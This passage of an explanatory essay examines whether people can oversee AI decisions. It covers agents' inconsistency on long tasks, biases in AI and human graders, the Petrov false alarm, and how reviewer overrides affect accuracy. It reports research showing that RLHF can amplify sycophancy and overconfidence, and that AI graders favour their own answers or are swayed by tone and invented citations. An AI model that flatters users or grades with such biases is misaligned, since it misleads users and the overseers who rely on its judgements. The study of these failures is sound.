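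In every setting, the variance share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On SWE-bench, o3-mini's share started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. Long reasoning might just reflect a hard question, so the researchers also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers had a much higher variance share but were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models had a lower variance share on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose. These results were very noisy. When o4-mini's answers were averaged, the variance fell in proportion to the number averaged, as the arithmetic predicts, and the bias didn't change. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

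Critics accept the correlation but dispute what it means. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the answer options than a short one can. If so, the result would reflect the questions much more than the models, and the median split doesn't rule this out. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the variance share doesn't reveal how large the error is. Grader B, for example, has the highest variance share but the smallest error. Others say that AI companies are already working hard to make their systems pursue goals coherently. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the study, replied that the companies work to reduce total error and put little pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. That is a fair answer, but it also concedes that the variance share can't show whether a system is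 safe.

The finding that agents behave less repeatably on long tasks is useful for oversight, and newer evidence supports it. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with randomness set as low as the settings allowed. They scored an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt will succeed five times in a row only 33% of the time, so a reviewer learns little from watching one successful demonstration.

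*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) separates tasks on which an agent always fails from those on which it sometimes fails. In the first group, the agent consistently takes a wrong path, which suggests it lacks the ability. In the second, it can do the task but gradually drifts away from the steps that work. This somewhat resembles human fatigue, but a person tires over a shift of many cases, while an agent can drift within a single case and start the next one fresh.

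### Human judges are inconsistent too

People differ from one another, and the same person may judge the same case differently on another day. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured both kinds of inconsistency in AI graders, which are language models that score answers or choose the better of two, and set the results beside published figures for people:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One AI grader with itself | 86% |
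| Different AI graders with each other | 76% |
| People, comparing chatbot answers in a controlled study | 81% |
| People, on the public site Chatbot Arena | 66% |

The human figures are best compared with the 76%, since both measure agreement between different judges. On that comparison, machines fall within the human range. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that qualified annotators often contradicted themselves, especially when the answers were complex and all of high quality.

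This isn't true of every task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. Agreement that close is easier to reach when some answers are plainly better than others. A hospital or a court would have to measure the noise in its own staff's judgements before deciding that a machine's noise is worse.

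### What sways a grader

Early AI graders were easily swayed, often preferring whichever answer came first or the longer one. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested how much of this remains in two graders from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each original prompt was sent twice to see how many verdicts changed by chance, and only changes beyond that were counted. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts per 100 for the two older graders, but at most 6 for the newer ones. Claims that most people preferred one answer, or that a famous model had written it, no longer had much effect either.

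GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured longer, padded answers, but all five newer graders marked a better answer down when the researchers padded it. The newer graders also still changed their verdicts when the researchers rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, or added an invented citation to it. These last results are hard to interpret because distrusting a fake citation may be good judgement, and an emotional rewrite may also make an answer less clear.

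Some recent graders still show the order effect. Norman and colleagues measured how far each grader's preference for the first position, over both orders, departed from an even split. The departure was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.083 for GPT-5.4, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. The last two also repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time, which makes them real examples of grader A. A company that tested its graders only for repeatability would have rated both highly.

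Models' preference for their own style is harder to establish. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models judging images and text tended to score their own answers higher, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that graders didn't always favour their own family of models. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, or because it misses mistakes on hard questions, whoever made them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as how much more often a grader picks its own wrong answer than a similar wrong answer from an equally capable model. Studies without such a control probably overstate the effect.

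Human graders have other weaknesses. They tire, which is why casinos rotate their dealers, and they anchor on the first figure or opinion they see. Fluent writing also persuades them. In *Human and AI collaboration failures and model performance gaps in cardiac surgery* (2026), senior surgeons rated five models' answers to 15 complex cases, then saw reference answers written by other surgeons and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.59% the other way. On the five most important criteria, 10.16% turned unfavourable. The surgeons had missed flaws in their own specialty even though the study asked them to look for flaws. Some of the revisions may reflect anchoring on the reference answers rather than better judgement. The models, such as GPT-4 and o1, are also old, but newer ones write at least as fluently, so the risk has probably not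 gone away.

Machines and people share some of these weaknesses. Earlier research reviewed by Lukassen and colleagues found that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and AI graders, so a human check is less likely to catch the errors these biases cause.

### When flawed ratings become training

Companies also use ratings to train models, so a rater's bias can end up in the model's behaviour. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers to the same prompt. The company combines their rankings and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. It then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

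Flattery shows how a small bias can grow along the way. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and 60% of raters choose that one. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into rewards by assuming that

P(rater prefers X to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of X − reward of Y))

If raters prefer the agreeable answer 60% of the time, it gets a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training favours high-reward answers, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the model's original behaviour. In theory, full training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(0.41/β). If the model originally agreed half the time, it will agree 60% of the time when β is 1, but 98% of the time when β is 0.1. Real training is messier, but a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model.

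*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing ratings in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how this preference passes into the reward and then into the model. Training increases flattery if the more agreeable of the answers the model already gives tend to receive higher rewards. Michael and colleagues suggest that training may increase overconfidence in the same way, because raters who like assured answers would reward it.

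Companies often check ratings by asking whether raters agree, but this doesn't reveal a bias they all share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that working conditions can cause such a bias. For example, raters rushing to meet the same quota may all favour answers that are quick to read, and their agreement will look like a sign of good ratings.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) concludes that no amount of preference data can remove flattery, because a choice between two answers doesn't record why the rater chose. More data of the same kind would repeat the bias, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a change to training that stops agreement from increasing. The reversal of the length preference also suggests that a known bias needn't last. Engineers still have to know about a bias before they can correct it.

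Replacing human raters with AI graders swaps the raters' biases for the graders'. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight cheaper graders that return a probability for each answer rather than writing a verdict. For four of the cues, including tone and order, the typical grader's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts without changing its verdict. Someone who reads only the verdicts would miss these shifts, but a company that uses the probability as a reward would be training on them.

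### What a reviewer can anticipate

A reviewer can expect a model to be overconfident on hard questions, give varying results on long tasks and agree too much with whatever the user believes. People tend to do all of these things in some form, so ordinary suspicion is of some use. A reviewer can also expect a model's performance to be uneven, but needs test results for the particular task to know where it is weak, because the questions that are hard for a model aren't reliably the ones that are hard for people.

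Individual machine failures are less predictable than human ones. Nobody can tell in advance which run of a capable agent will drift from its task, or which harmless change of wording will cause an error, although repeating the task will often expose both problems. Repetition won't expose a bias that is the same in every run, and high stated confidence may hide it. If the model's answer also matches what a surgeon already thinks, the surgeon has no reason to check it further.

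## Why are contextual cues hard for machines to use?

Contextual cues are facts about the surrounding situation that change what the main evidence means. A surgeon who agrees with a model's answer may still find a reason to doubt it in a cue the model never received. For example, a patient who joked with the staff yesterday may be silent today, or a nurse may mention that two patients with the same surname came in overnight, which means a clean scan could belong to the wrong patient.

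A machine can fail to use a cue because the cue is missing from its input, training has led it to discount the cue, or nobody foresaw that the cue would matter, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

### Missing, discounted and unforeseen cues

The simplest case is when the machine never receives the cue. A haemorrhage detector receives the pixels of a scan, but no information about how the patient is behaving or what people on the ward are saying. Improving how it reads pixels won't provide that information.

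A discounted cue reaches the machine but has no effect. Suppose a hospital trains a program to predict which patients will be back within a month of going home, and one of its inputs is whether the patient lives alone. In the training records, 10% of patients who lived alone came back, and so did 10% of the others, because nurses visited everyone who lived alone. The program therefore learns to give this input no weight. Then the hospital cuts the visits, and the rate for patients who live alone rises to 25%. The program still predicts 10%, with the crucial fact sitting in its input. Retraining would correct this, but only after enough patients had come to harm to show up in the records. (The shortcuts that vision models learn are the reverse, since there training gives weight to a background that doesn't deserve it.)

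Nobody would think to list a cue they hadn't foreseen. In 1983 a Soviet satellite apparently misidentified sunlight glinting off high clouds as the exhaust of American missiles. Its designers had chosen a viewing angle that would reduce glare from the sun, but they hadn't foreseen the rare alignment that made the clouds reflect sunlight toward the satellite.

### The broken leg

In the 1950s the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas and mostly favoured the formulas. Opponents such as Gordon Allport, whom Meehl quoted, held that facts about a group can't establish anything about one person. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, Allport argued, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending.

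Meehl gave the critics a better example than their own. A sociologist's equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg, which would lead any sensible person to drop the equation.

The equation left out broken legs because they are rare. If the professor has a broken leg on one evening in 1,000, a sample of 750 evenings has a 47% chance of containing no such evening. Even a perfect rule about broken legs could change the prediction on only 0.1% of evenings, so a modeller who chooses inputs by their effect on accuracy has good reason to leave it out. The sociologist doesn't need data on injured cinema-goers because it is general knowledge that going out requires walking.

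Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, put the broken-leg condition into symbols. Let x mean that a disease is present, a that the algorithm reports it and h that the person does. The condition is

P(x and not-a and h) > 0, and P(not-x and a and not-h) > 0

The condition is met when the person sometimes catches a disease the algorithm misses and sometimes correctly rejects one it wrongly reports. This condition is much looser than Meehl's example, because any two fallible observers with independent errors satisfy it. In the earlier example of 1,000 head scans, a radiologist who independently spots 90% of bleeds would catch four or five of the detector's five misses from the same images alone. Corrections by staff therefore don't show that they are using context, and a hospital would have to check whether corrections become rarer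 when staff see only what the machine sees.

Meehl also worried that people would see broken legs everywhere. Whether their overrides help on balance is the subject of the next section.

### The frame problem

People see at once that a broken leg matters and a new hat doesn't. The frame problem is the difficulty of explaining how a machine could do the same or, as Wheeler (2008) puts it in *Cognition in Context*, how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to what is relevant in a given context.

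The term "frame problem" originally had a narrower meaning. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined it in the 1960s, when they were trying to make programs plan by logical proof. For example, a program might have to prove that one person can talk to another by looking up a number and dialling it. The program needs rules for what each action changes, such as that looking up a number makes it known. It also has to prove that the caller still has a telephone after opening the phone book, which those rules don't imply. With m facts and n actions, the programmer might have to write m × n statements about what stays the same. For 1,000 facts and 100 actions, that would be 100,000 statements, nearly all too obvious for a person to think of.

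McCarthy and Hayes also described a difficulty closer to the broken leg. A phone call might fail because the page is missing from the phone book, somebody has inked out the number, or the line is dead, and more reasons can always be added. They tentatively suggested letting the program conclude that a call normally succeeds unless it has a fact that prevents this. The program then doesn't have to rule out every mishap before it acts. But somebody still has to write the rule that a dead line prevents a call. Without that rule, a program that has the fact "the line is dead" will still dial.

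In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett applies the term "frame problem" to the broader problem of using the right part of what one knows in the time available. He imagines a robot, R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out to save the battery. The bomb is also on the wagon, and R1 has this fact in its memory, but it never works out that moving the wagon will move the bomb too. The designers then build a robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. Its bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones, and its bomb goes off while it is still listing the ones to ignore.

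The third robot's failure matters most to anyone who hopes to solve the problem with more information. Deciding that a fact is irrelevant also takes time, so a machine doesn't have time to consider every fact and discard most of them. People somehow avoid this problem. Dennett points out that someone making a midnight sandwich would change plans at once if they learned the turkey was poisoned, but they don't first run through a list of possible poisons.

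### Dreyfus and Suchman on being in a situation

Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, expected that a few million facts about everyday objects would give a computer common sense. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus replied that the main difficulty was knowing which facts mattered, not storing them. Minsky proposed organising the facts into "frames", outlines of typical situations such as a birthday party, each with the facts that normally matter there. But a program must recognise the situation before it can choose the right frame. If that takes another frame, the program needs a further frame to choose that one, and so on without end. According to Physics World, Dreyfus concluded that no amount of extra knowledge or computing power would yield a "frame of all frames".

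Dreyfus thought people escape the regress because they don't start from neutral facts and then look for the relevant ones. Someone who has learned their way around a city sees a street as the way home, without first working out its significance. This is a convincing description of skill, but it doesn't explain how the brain does it. Dennett argued that people must use the information somehow, consciously or not, or else their skill would be luck or magic. If he is right, the frame problem is a puzzle about minds in general, and machines might solve it too. Dreyfus himself accepted that a machine modelled more closely on the brain might succeed.

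The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, reached a related position by watching people use a photocopier. She begins by contrasting European navigators, who plot a course in advance and work to stay on it, with navigators from Truk, in the Pacific, who start with only a destination and steer by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. A Trukese navigator can point to his destination at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman argues that all action resembles Trukese navigation to some degree. Plans are vague because they have to leave room for circumstances nobody can foresee, and accounts given afterwards make the action look more planned than it was.

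The photocopier had an "expert" help system whose designers assumed that users follow plans. Two people working together can see the same jammed paper, and they notice and repair misunderstandings as they go, but the help system couldn't do this. Suchman concludes that the system's insensitivity to particular circumstances was its basic limitation but also helped its designers, since they could not have written instructions for every situation a user might get into.

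### What language models have changed

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus describe an early split in AI between researchers who built on logic and those who built on statistics and learning. The argument about a regress of frames is aimed at the first group, but today's language models come from the second group's work. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text which things tend to be relevant to which others. Nobody writes m × n statements for it, and it has no explicit frame to select before it can respond.

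This solves much of the broken-leg problem. Meehl's equation had a fixed set of inputs and nowhere to enter an injury. A user can tell a current chat model that the professor has broken a leg, and the model will revise its forecast without having seen a similar case. The change is also strong evidence against Dreyfus's prediction, since much of it came from more data and computing power.

Passing such a test is still easier than noticing a cue in real work. People don't mention a broken leg in a two-line question without a reason, so the mention shows that the leg matters. In a hospital, the same fact might be one line among thousands. As the previous section noted, even Anthropic's Fable 5 was somewhat overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried.

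Unstated context is even harder to use. *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing 18 vision-language models with 2,043 people on 40 unpublished photographs of ordinary places, such as a thrift shop. Some of the 15 tasks called for plain description, while others were about what the place would smell like, how safe it would feel or how it might look five minutes later. Three tasks concerned affordances, the actions a scene allows a person to take. Participants listed things one might do there, said where they would sit down to rest, and told an imaginary blind person how to walk through.

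Many of these questions have no correct answer, so the researchers measured how much each model's descriptions differed from people's, relative to how much people's descriptions differed from each other. The models came close to human level on general knowledge of the scene and did worst on affordances. Neither rewording the prompts nor giving the models explicit information about the layout closed the gap, and newer models did no better than older ones.

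The researchers suggest that machines struggle with contextual cues because people rarely write them down. Captions seldom mention that someone could sit on the low wall, because readers know this from physical experience. Similarly, a doctor who sees a patient stride into the room is unlikely to record it in the medical notes.

The measure has a weakness for judging oversight because it scores models on similarity to people, so a model that proposes an unusual but good seat gets a worse score. The newest models in the test, which included GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also date from 2025. Models do better with social context, as the newest models' descriptions of Murlidaran and Eckstein's film stills showed. Current models seem to pick up much of the unstated meaning in what they are shown but still have trouble judging what a body can do in a place.

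Suchman's argument has held up better than Dreyfus's because it depends less on how a machine reasons than on what information it can access. A language model that reasons perfectly about a photocopier still can't detect a paper jam unless someone describes it or points a camera at it. Giving an agent tools to check its surroundings helps. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that kept checking their sensors instead of relying on a stored description that would go out of date. Dreyfus objected that those robots responded only to a few fixed features. Agents built on language models can check many more things, but they still have to decide which ones are worth checking.

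### The Petrov incident

A well-known case of a person using context to reject a machine's alarm happened shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, a secret centre near Moscow that judged alarms from a new satellite network called Oko. Ground radar could give Soviet leaders about 15 minutes' warning of an American attack. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the satellites as an attempt to extend this to about 30 minutes. Petrov knew the system well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that he spent most of his time tuning its software, and that the system had gone into service before it was fully ready.

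Petrov described the night of the alert in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". More alarms followed, until the system had reported five missiles from a base in Montana. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest", and the target had passed 28 or 29 checks.

Some of the context made an attack more believable. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner that month, and NATO was about to hold an exercise that Soviet leaders feared might be cover for an invasion. Against this, Petrov weighed several facts that the satellite computers did not take into account:

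- His briefings had led him to expect a massive American first strike, and five missiles made little sense as the start of a war.
- Another group of operators, who were also watching the American missile forces, had registered no missiles.
- Ground radar had not confirmed a launch. This was weak evidence in the first minutes, because the radar could detect missiles only well after they had taken off, but he considered it more reliable than the satellites.
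- The alert was suspiciously clean. He doubted that a real target could have passed all those checks under the circumstances.

The rules required Petrov to rely on the computer readouts and classed the other operators as a support service, but he phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. After 23 minutes without an explosion, he knew he had been right.

Russia Matters reports that the alerts in the Petrov incident went to the General Staff automatically, and Forden and colleagues think this is possible. If so, Petrov's superiors already had the alarm when he gave them his judgement of it, although popular accounts often say he kept it from them.

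In the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), Petrov said of his decision, "I was only 50/50." He also said he had no time to think about starting a world war because he was trying to decide how far to trust the computer. He told the BBC his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm.

### What one success can prove

Petrov probably did not prevent a war single-handedly. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, said in an Associated Press story carried by the Los Angeles Times that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation before firing. Chatham House describes the danger as a possible preliminary command, which would have readied the chain of command to pass on a launch order. That would have been frightening on such a tense night, but it would still have been several steps short of a launch.

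The outcome is also weak evidence of how good his judgement was. No American attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have had a perfect record. In signal detection terms, there were chances for a correct rejection but none for a hit. If Petrov's own estimate was right, the same decision would be wrong in half of such cases. His main argument could also have failed, since an enemy might have fired a few missiles at command centres before launching the rest. People tell this story because it ended well, and they would not have celebrated a duty officer in a film for reasoning his way out of a real warning.

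The incident is better evidence about the machine than about human judgement. Useful facts existed outside the machine's inputs, and a person could combine them within minutes. Engineers could have supplied some of these facts by connecting the radar to the satellite computers, or by programming a rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike, although an enemy who learned of that rule could have exploited it. It is harder to imagine them programming in Petrov's knowledge that the system was half-finished, since the people who rushed it into service would have had to admit that it was unfinished.

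### More sensors, more records, longer inputs

The Soviet engineers did add a sensor. Forden and colleagues write that a satellite in a different orbit apparently began watching the same missile fields as a backup the following year. At least one of the two viewing angles would then always be free of reflections. Extra sensors are good at supplying a missing cue once somebody knows what is missing, but they can also add delay. Waiting for the radar would also have guarded against the false alarm, but it would have given up the extra 15 minutes the satellites were built to provide.

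Hospitals can make similar improvements by also giving a haemorrhage detector the referral letter and the list of medicines, which can show that the patient fell or takes a blood thinner. Language models make this easier because they accept ordinary prose. This is clearly worth trying for cues that somebody already writes down.

More data helps less when a program already has a cue but discounts it. The program that ignored whether patients lived alone already had that information. Extra inputs can make matters worse, because some will seem useful by luck. If a hospital tests 1,000 worthless items at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will appear to predict the outcome. A stricter test would remove most of these, but it would also remove real cues that are too rare to pass it, such as broken legs.

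Records often miss unforeseen cues because they contain mainly what somebody thought worth recording. Campagner and colleagues allow in their mathematics for a situation that has no complete description. People can't put some of what they know into words, such as a Trukese navigator's course or a nurse's sense that a patient looks wrong. They may leave out other things when writing a record. A nurse might tell a friend that the surgeon's hands were shaking this morning, but hesitate to type it into a file the surgeon can read.

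Instead of choosing what to record, a hospital could put cameras and microphones on the ward. These would also record visitors, other patients and private conversations between staff, and most of these people would gain nothing from it. Patients who know about the microphones may stop saying things a doctor needs to hear.

Someone or something then has to sift through the recordings, the same problem Dennett's third robot faced. Passing the extra facts to the overseer only shifts that work to them. If the system shows 40 background facts per patient, and one patient in 20 has a single fact that matters, the overseer reads 800 facts for every one that matters, and most people will start skimming after a few shifts.

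Letting staff tell the model what they notice is simpler than having it monitor patients directly. A nurse who types "not himself today" gives the model a relevant fact without the need for a microphone over the bed. But the nurse has to notice the change and think it worth typing.

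## Do people improve decisions by adding context?

A nurse who thinks a patient is "not himself today" can either enter that observation into the system or override the system's recommendation. People often make worse decisions than a machine even when they have all the machine's information plus one more fact. In principle this should never happen, because they can ignore the extra fact whenever it doesn't help. But they give a useful fact too much weight, or they act on a fact that has nothing to do with the outcome.

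### Clinical and statistical prediction

Paul Meehl, who came up with the broken-leg example, compared experts with formulas on a narrow kind of question, in which both get the same data and there are only a few possible outcomes. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces the evidence back to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied parole in Illinois. Burgess scored each man on 21 factors, such as whether he had ever held a job, giving one point for each favourable factor. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

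Burgess also compared his method with the judgements of two prison psychiatrists. When the score predicted that a man would keep to his parole, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it predicted a violation, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the score gave a prediction for every man.

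Later studies had mostly similar results. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Recht reports that formulas were clearly better in 46% of the 136 predictions examined and experts in fewer than 6%, with the rest close to a tie. In a second meta-analysis, from 2006, formulas did better in 52% of 48 predictions and experts in 10%.

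Recht argues that the rules of the contest nearly guarantee this result. Suppose 30 of every 100 people with a certain record reoffend. A formula that gives all of them a 30% risk gets an average Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better). An expert who gives half of them 10% and the other half 50%, but can't tell who is more likely to reoffend, gets 0.25. Nobody who sees only the record can consistently beat a forecast equal to the average rate for people with that record.

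The argument no longer applies when the expert has a fact that the formula lacks. Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such facts, but he said someone should count how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different.

### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases, such as bleed or no bleed, and gets 900 right. A reviewer overrides 60 of its answers. Because each case has only two possible answers, an override always corrects the answer if the machine was wrong and always introduces an error if it was right.

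| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 865 | 75 | 940 |
| Reviewer overrides | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The reviewer corrects 25 answers and spoils 35, so the number of right answers falls from 900 to 890. In general, if a reviewer overrides n answers and a share h of them were wrong,

change in right answers = nh − n(1 − h) = n(2h − 1)

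This is positive only if h is above one half. Here h is 25/60, or 42%.

Someone who overrode 60 answers at random would correct about 6 errors and introduce about 54, leaving 852 answers right. This reviewer is four times as good as chance at finding the machine's errors, and probably has information the machine lacks, but the overrides still make the results worse.

If the machine's accuracy is a, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share s of its right answers, overriding helps only if

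c / s > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is 9 for a machine that is 90% accurate and 49 for one that is 98% accurate. The reviewer in the example corrects 25% of the errors and spoils 3.9% of the right answers, a ratio of 6.4.

Errors often have unequal costs, though. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, adding a flag gains k when the machine had missed something and loses 1 when it hadn't. Adding a flag therefore helps on average if hk > 1 − h, or

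h > 1 / (1 + k)

Removing a flag gains 1 if the flag was a false alarm and loses k if it wasn't, so h has to be above k/(1 + k). When k is 10, a reviewer who adds flags needs to be right only 9% of the time, but one who removes them needs to be right 91% of the time. Here are the same 60 overrides, split by direction, with the net benefit measured in false alarms avoided:

| | Correct | Mistaken | Net benefit, k = 1 | Net benefit, k = 10 |
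|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a flag | 15 | 25 | −10 | +125 |
| Removes a flag | 10 | 10 | 0 | −90 |
| Total | 25 | 35 | −10 | +35 |

These overrides lower accuracy but reduce harm whenever k is above 3. The hospital would do even better if it let the reviewer add flags freely but asked for a second opinion before removing one.

### Judges who override risk scores

American bail judges decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial, often with an algorithm's risk score in front of them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the algorithm in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

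Judges are hard to score because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, and the researchers used those defendants' behaviour to estimate how defendants jailed by stricter judges would have behaved. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge wouldn't look worse just for being lenient.

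On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate (missing a court date or being arrested again) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better and worse judges used the facts in the algorithm in much the same way, but differed in how they used facts it left out. The worse judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address and too little on aggravating factors that court staff had noted, such as a threat to a victim. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances.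 Judges in this city usually decide from a written report before a short video hearing, so the better judges' advantage probably didn't come from reading defendants' faces.

Only about six of the 62 judges are in the better group, and the estimates are too noisy to identify them with confidence. The explanation of what makes a good judge is therefore much less certain than the finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm.

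A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. In a random half of them, the judge saw the recommendation of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment. The judge disagreed with the tool in 30% of cases without seeing its recommendation and 24% after seeing it. Seeing it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Always following the tool would have been less accurate than letting the judge decide without it, largely because more people who would have caused no trouble would have faced cash bail.

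The two studies used different tools and tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. A tool can rank defendants well and still do badly because its cut-off is too strict. The results would be consistent if judges are fairly good at deciding how many people to release but poor at deciding which ones.

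Other evidence suggests that much of what judges add is noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review a study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained one model to predict crime and another to imitate the judges. Even the imitating model reduced crime more than the judges did. It copied their general habits but lacked their private information and was unaffected by their moods. If the private information had improved the judges' decisions much on balance, the imitating model should have done worse than they did.

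Some overrides seem to reflect racial prejudice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Virginia judges' departures from a sentencing tool's advice were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. The Intercept (2020) reports that Kentucky judges more often overrode a moderate risk score to impose cash bail when the defendant was Black.

Pressure also affects whether judges follow a recommendation, even when they have learned nothing new about the defendant. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal, with little change in misconduct. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal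 cases, perhaps because it protected judges from some of the blame if things went wrong.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

The bail studies have to infer how judges used their extra information, whereas *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) controlled who received it and when. In the experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays in four conditions: the image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's history, and with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 model, had been trained only on images.

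A patient's history can change what an image means. For example, a cloudy patch on an X-ray may be pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, and without one the radiologist has to take cancer more seriously.

The researchers measured the gap between each radiologist's stated probability of disease and the combined verdict of five chest specialists. Giving radiologists the patient's history narrowed the average gap by 4.0%. Giving them the AI's predictions did not significantly narrow it on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them and they moved towards its answers. The predictions improved radiologists' estimates when the AI was confident that disease was absent and worsened them when it was unsure.

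Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent evidence even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a shadow moves a radiologist from even odds of disease to 3 to 1, or 75%, and the AI also arrives at 3 to 1 because of the same shadow. Counting these as separate evidence gives 9 to 1, or 90%, when the right answer is still 75%.

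Context helped a little here, but the specialists who set the standard had also read the history. If a misleading note pushed everyone towards the same wrong diagnosis, the experiment would count that as an improvement. The researchers got similar results with several other standards, though all of these also relied on radiologists' opinions rather than something like a biopsy.

### Testing whether experts know something extra

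*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether an expert has useful information beyond an algorithm's inputs. Comparing accuracy can't show this, because the expert may have the information but use it badly. The test relies on pairs of cases with identical inputs, which any algorithm using only those inputs has to treat alike. If the expert knows nothing extra, swapping the expert's two decisions should be as likely to improve them as to make them worse.

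Imagine 100 pairs of emergency patients. In 88 pairs, the doctor made the same decision about both patients or both had the same outcome, so swapping the two decisions would not change how many were correct. In the other 12, the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need a hospital.

| | Pairs | Effect of swapping the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor admitted the patient who needed it | 10 | Two more errors per pair |
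| Doctor admitted the other patient | 2 | Two fewer errors per pair |
| Same decision or same outcome | 88 | None |

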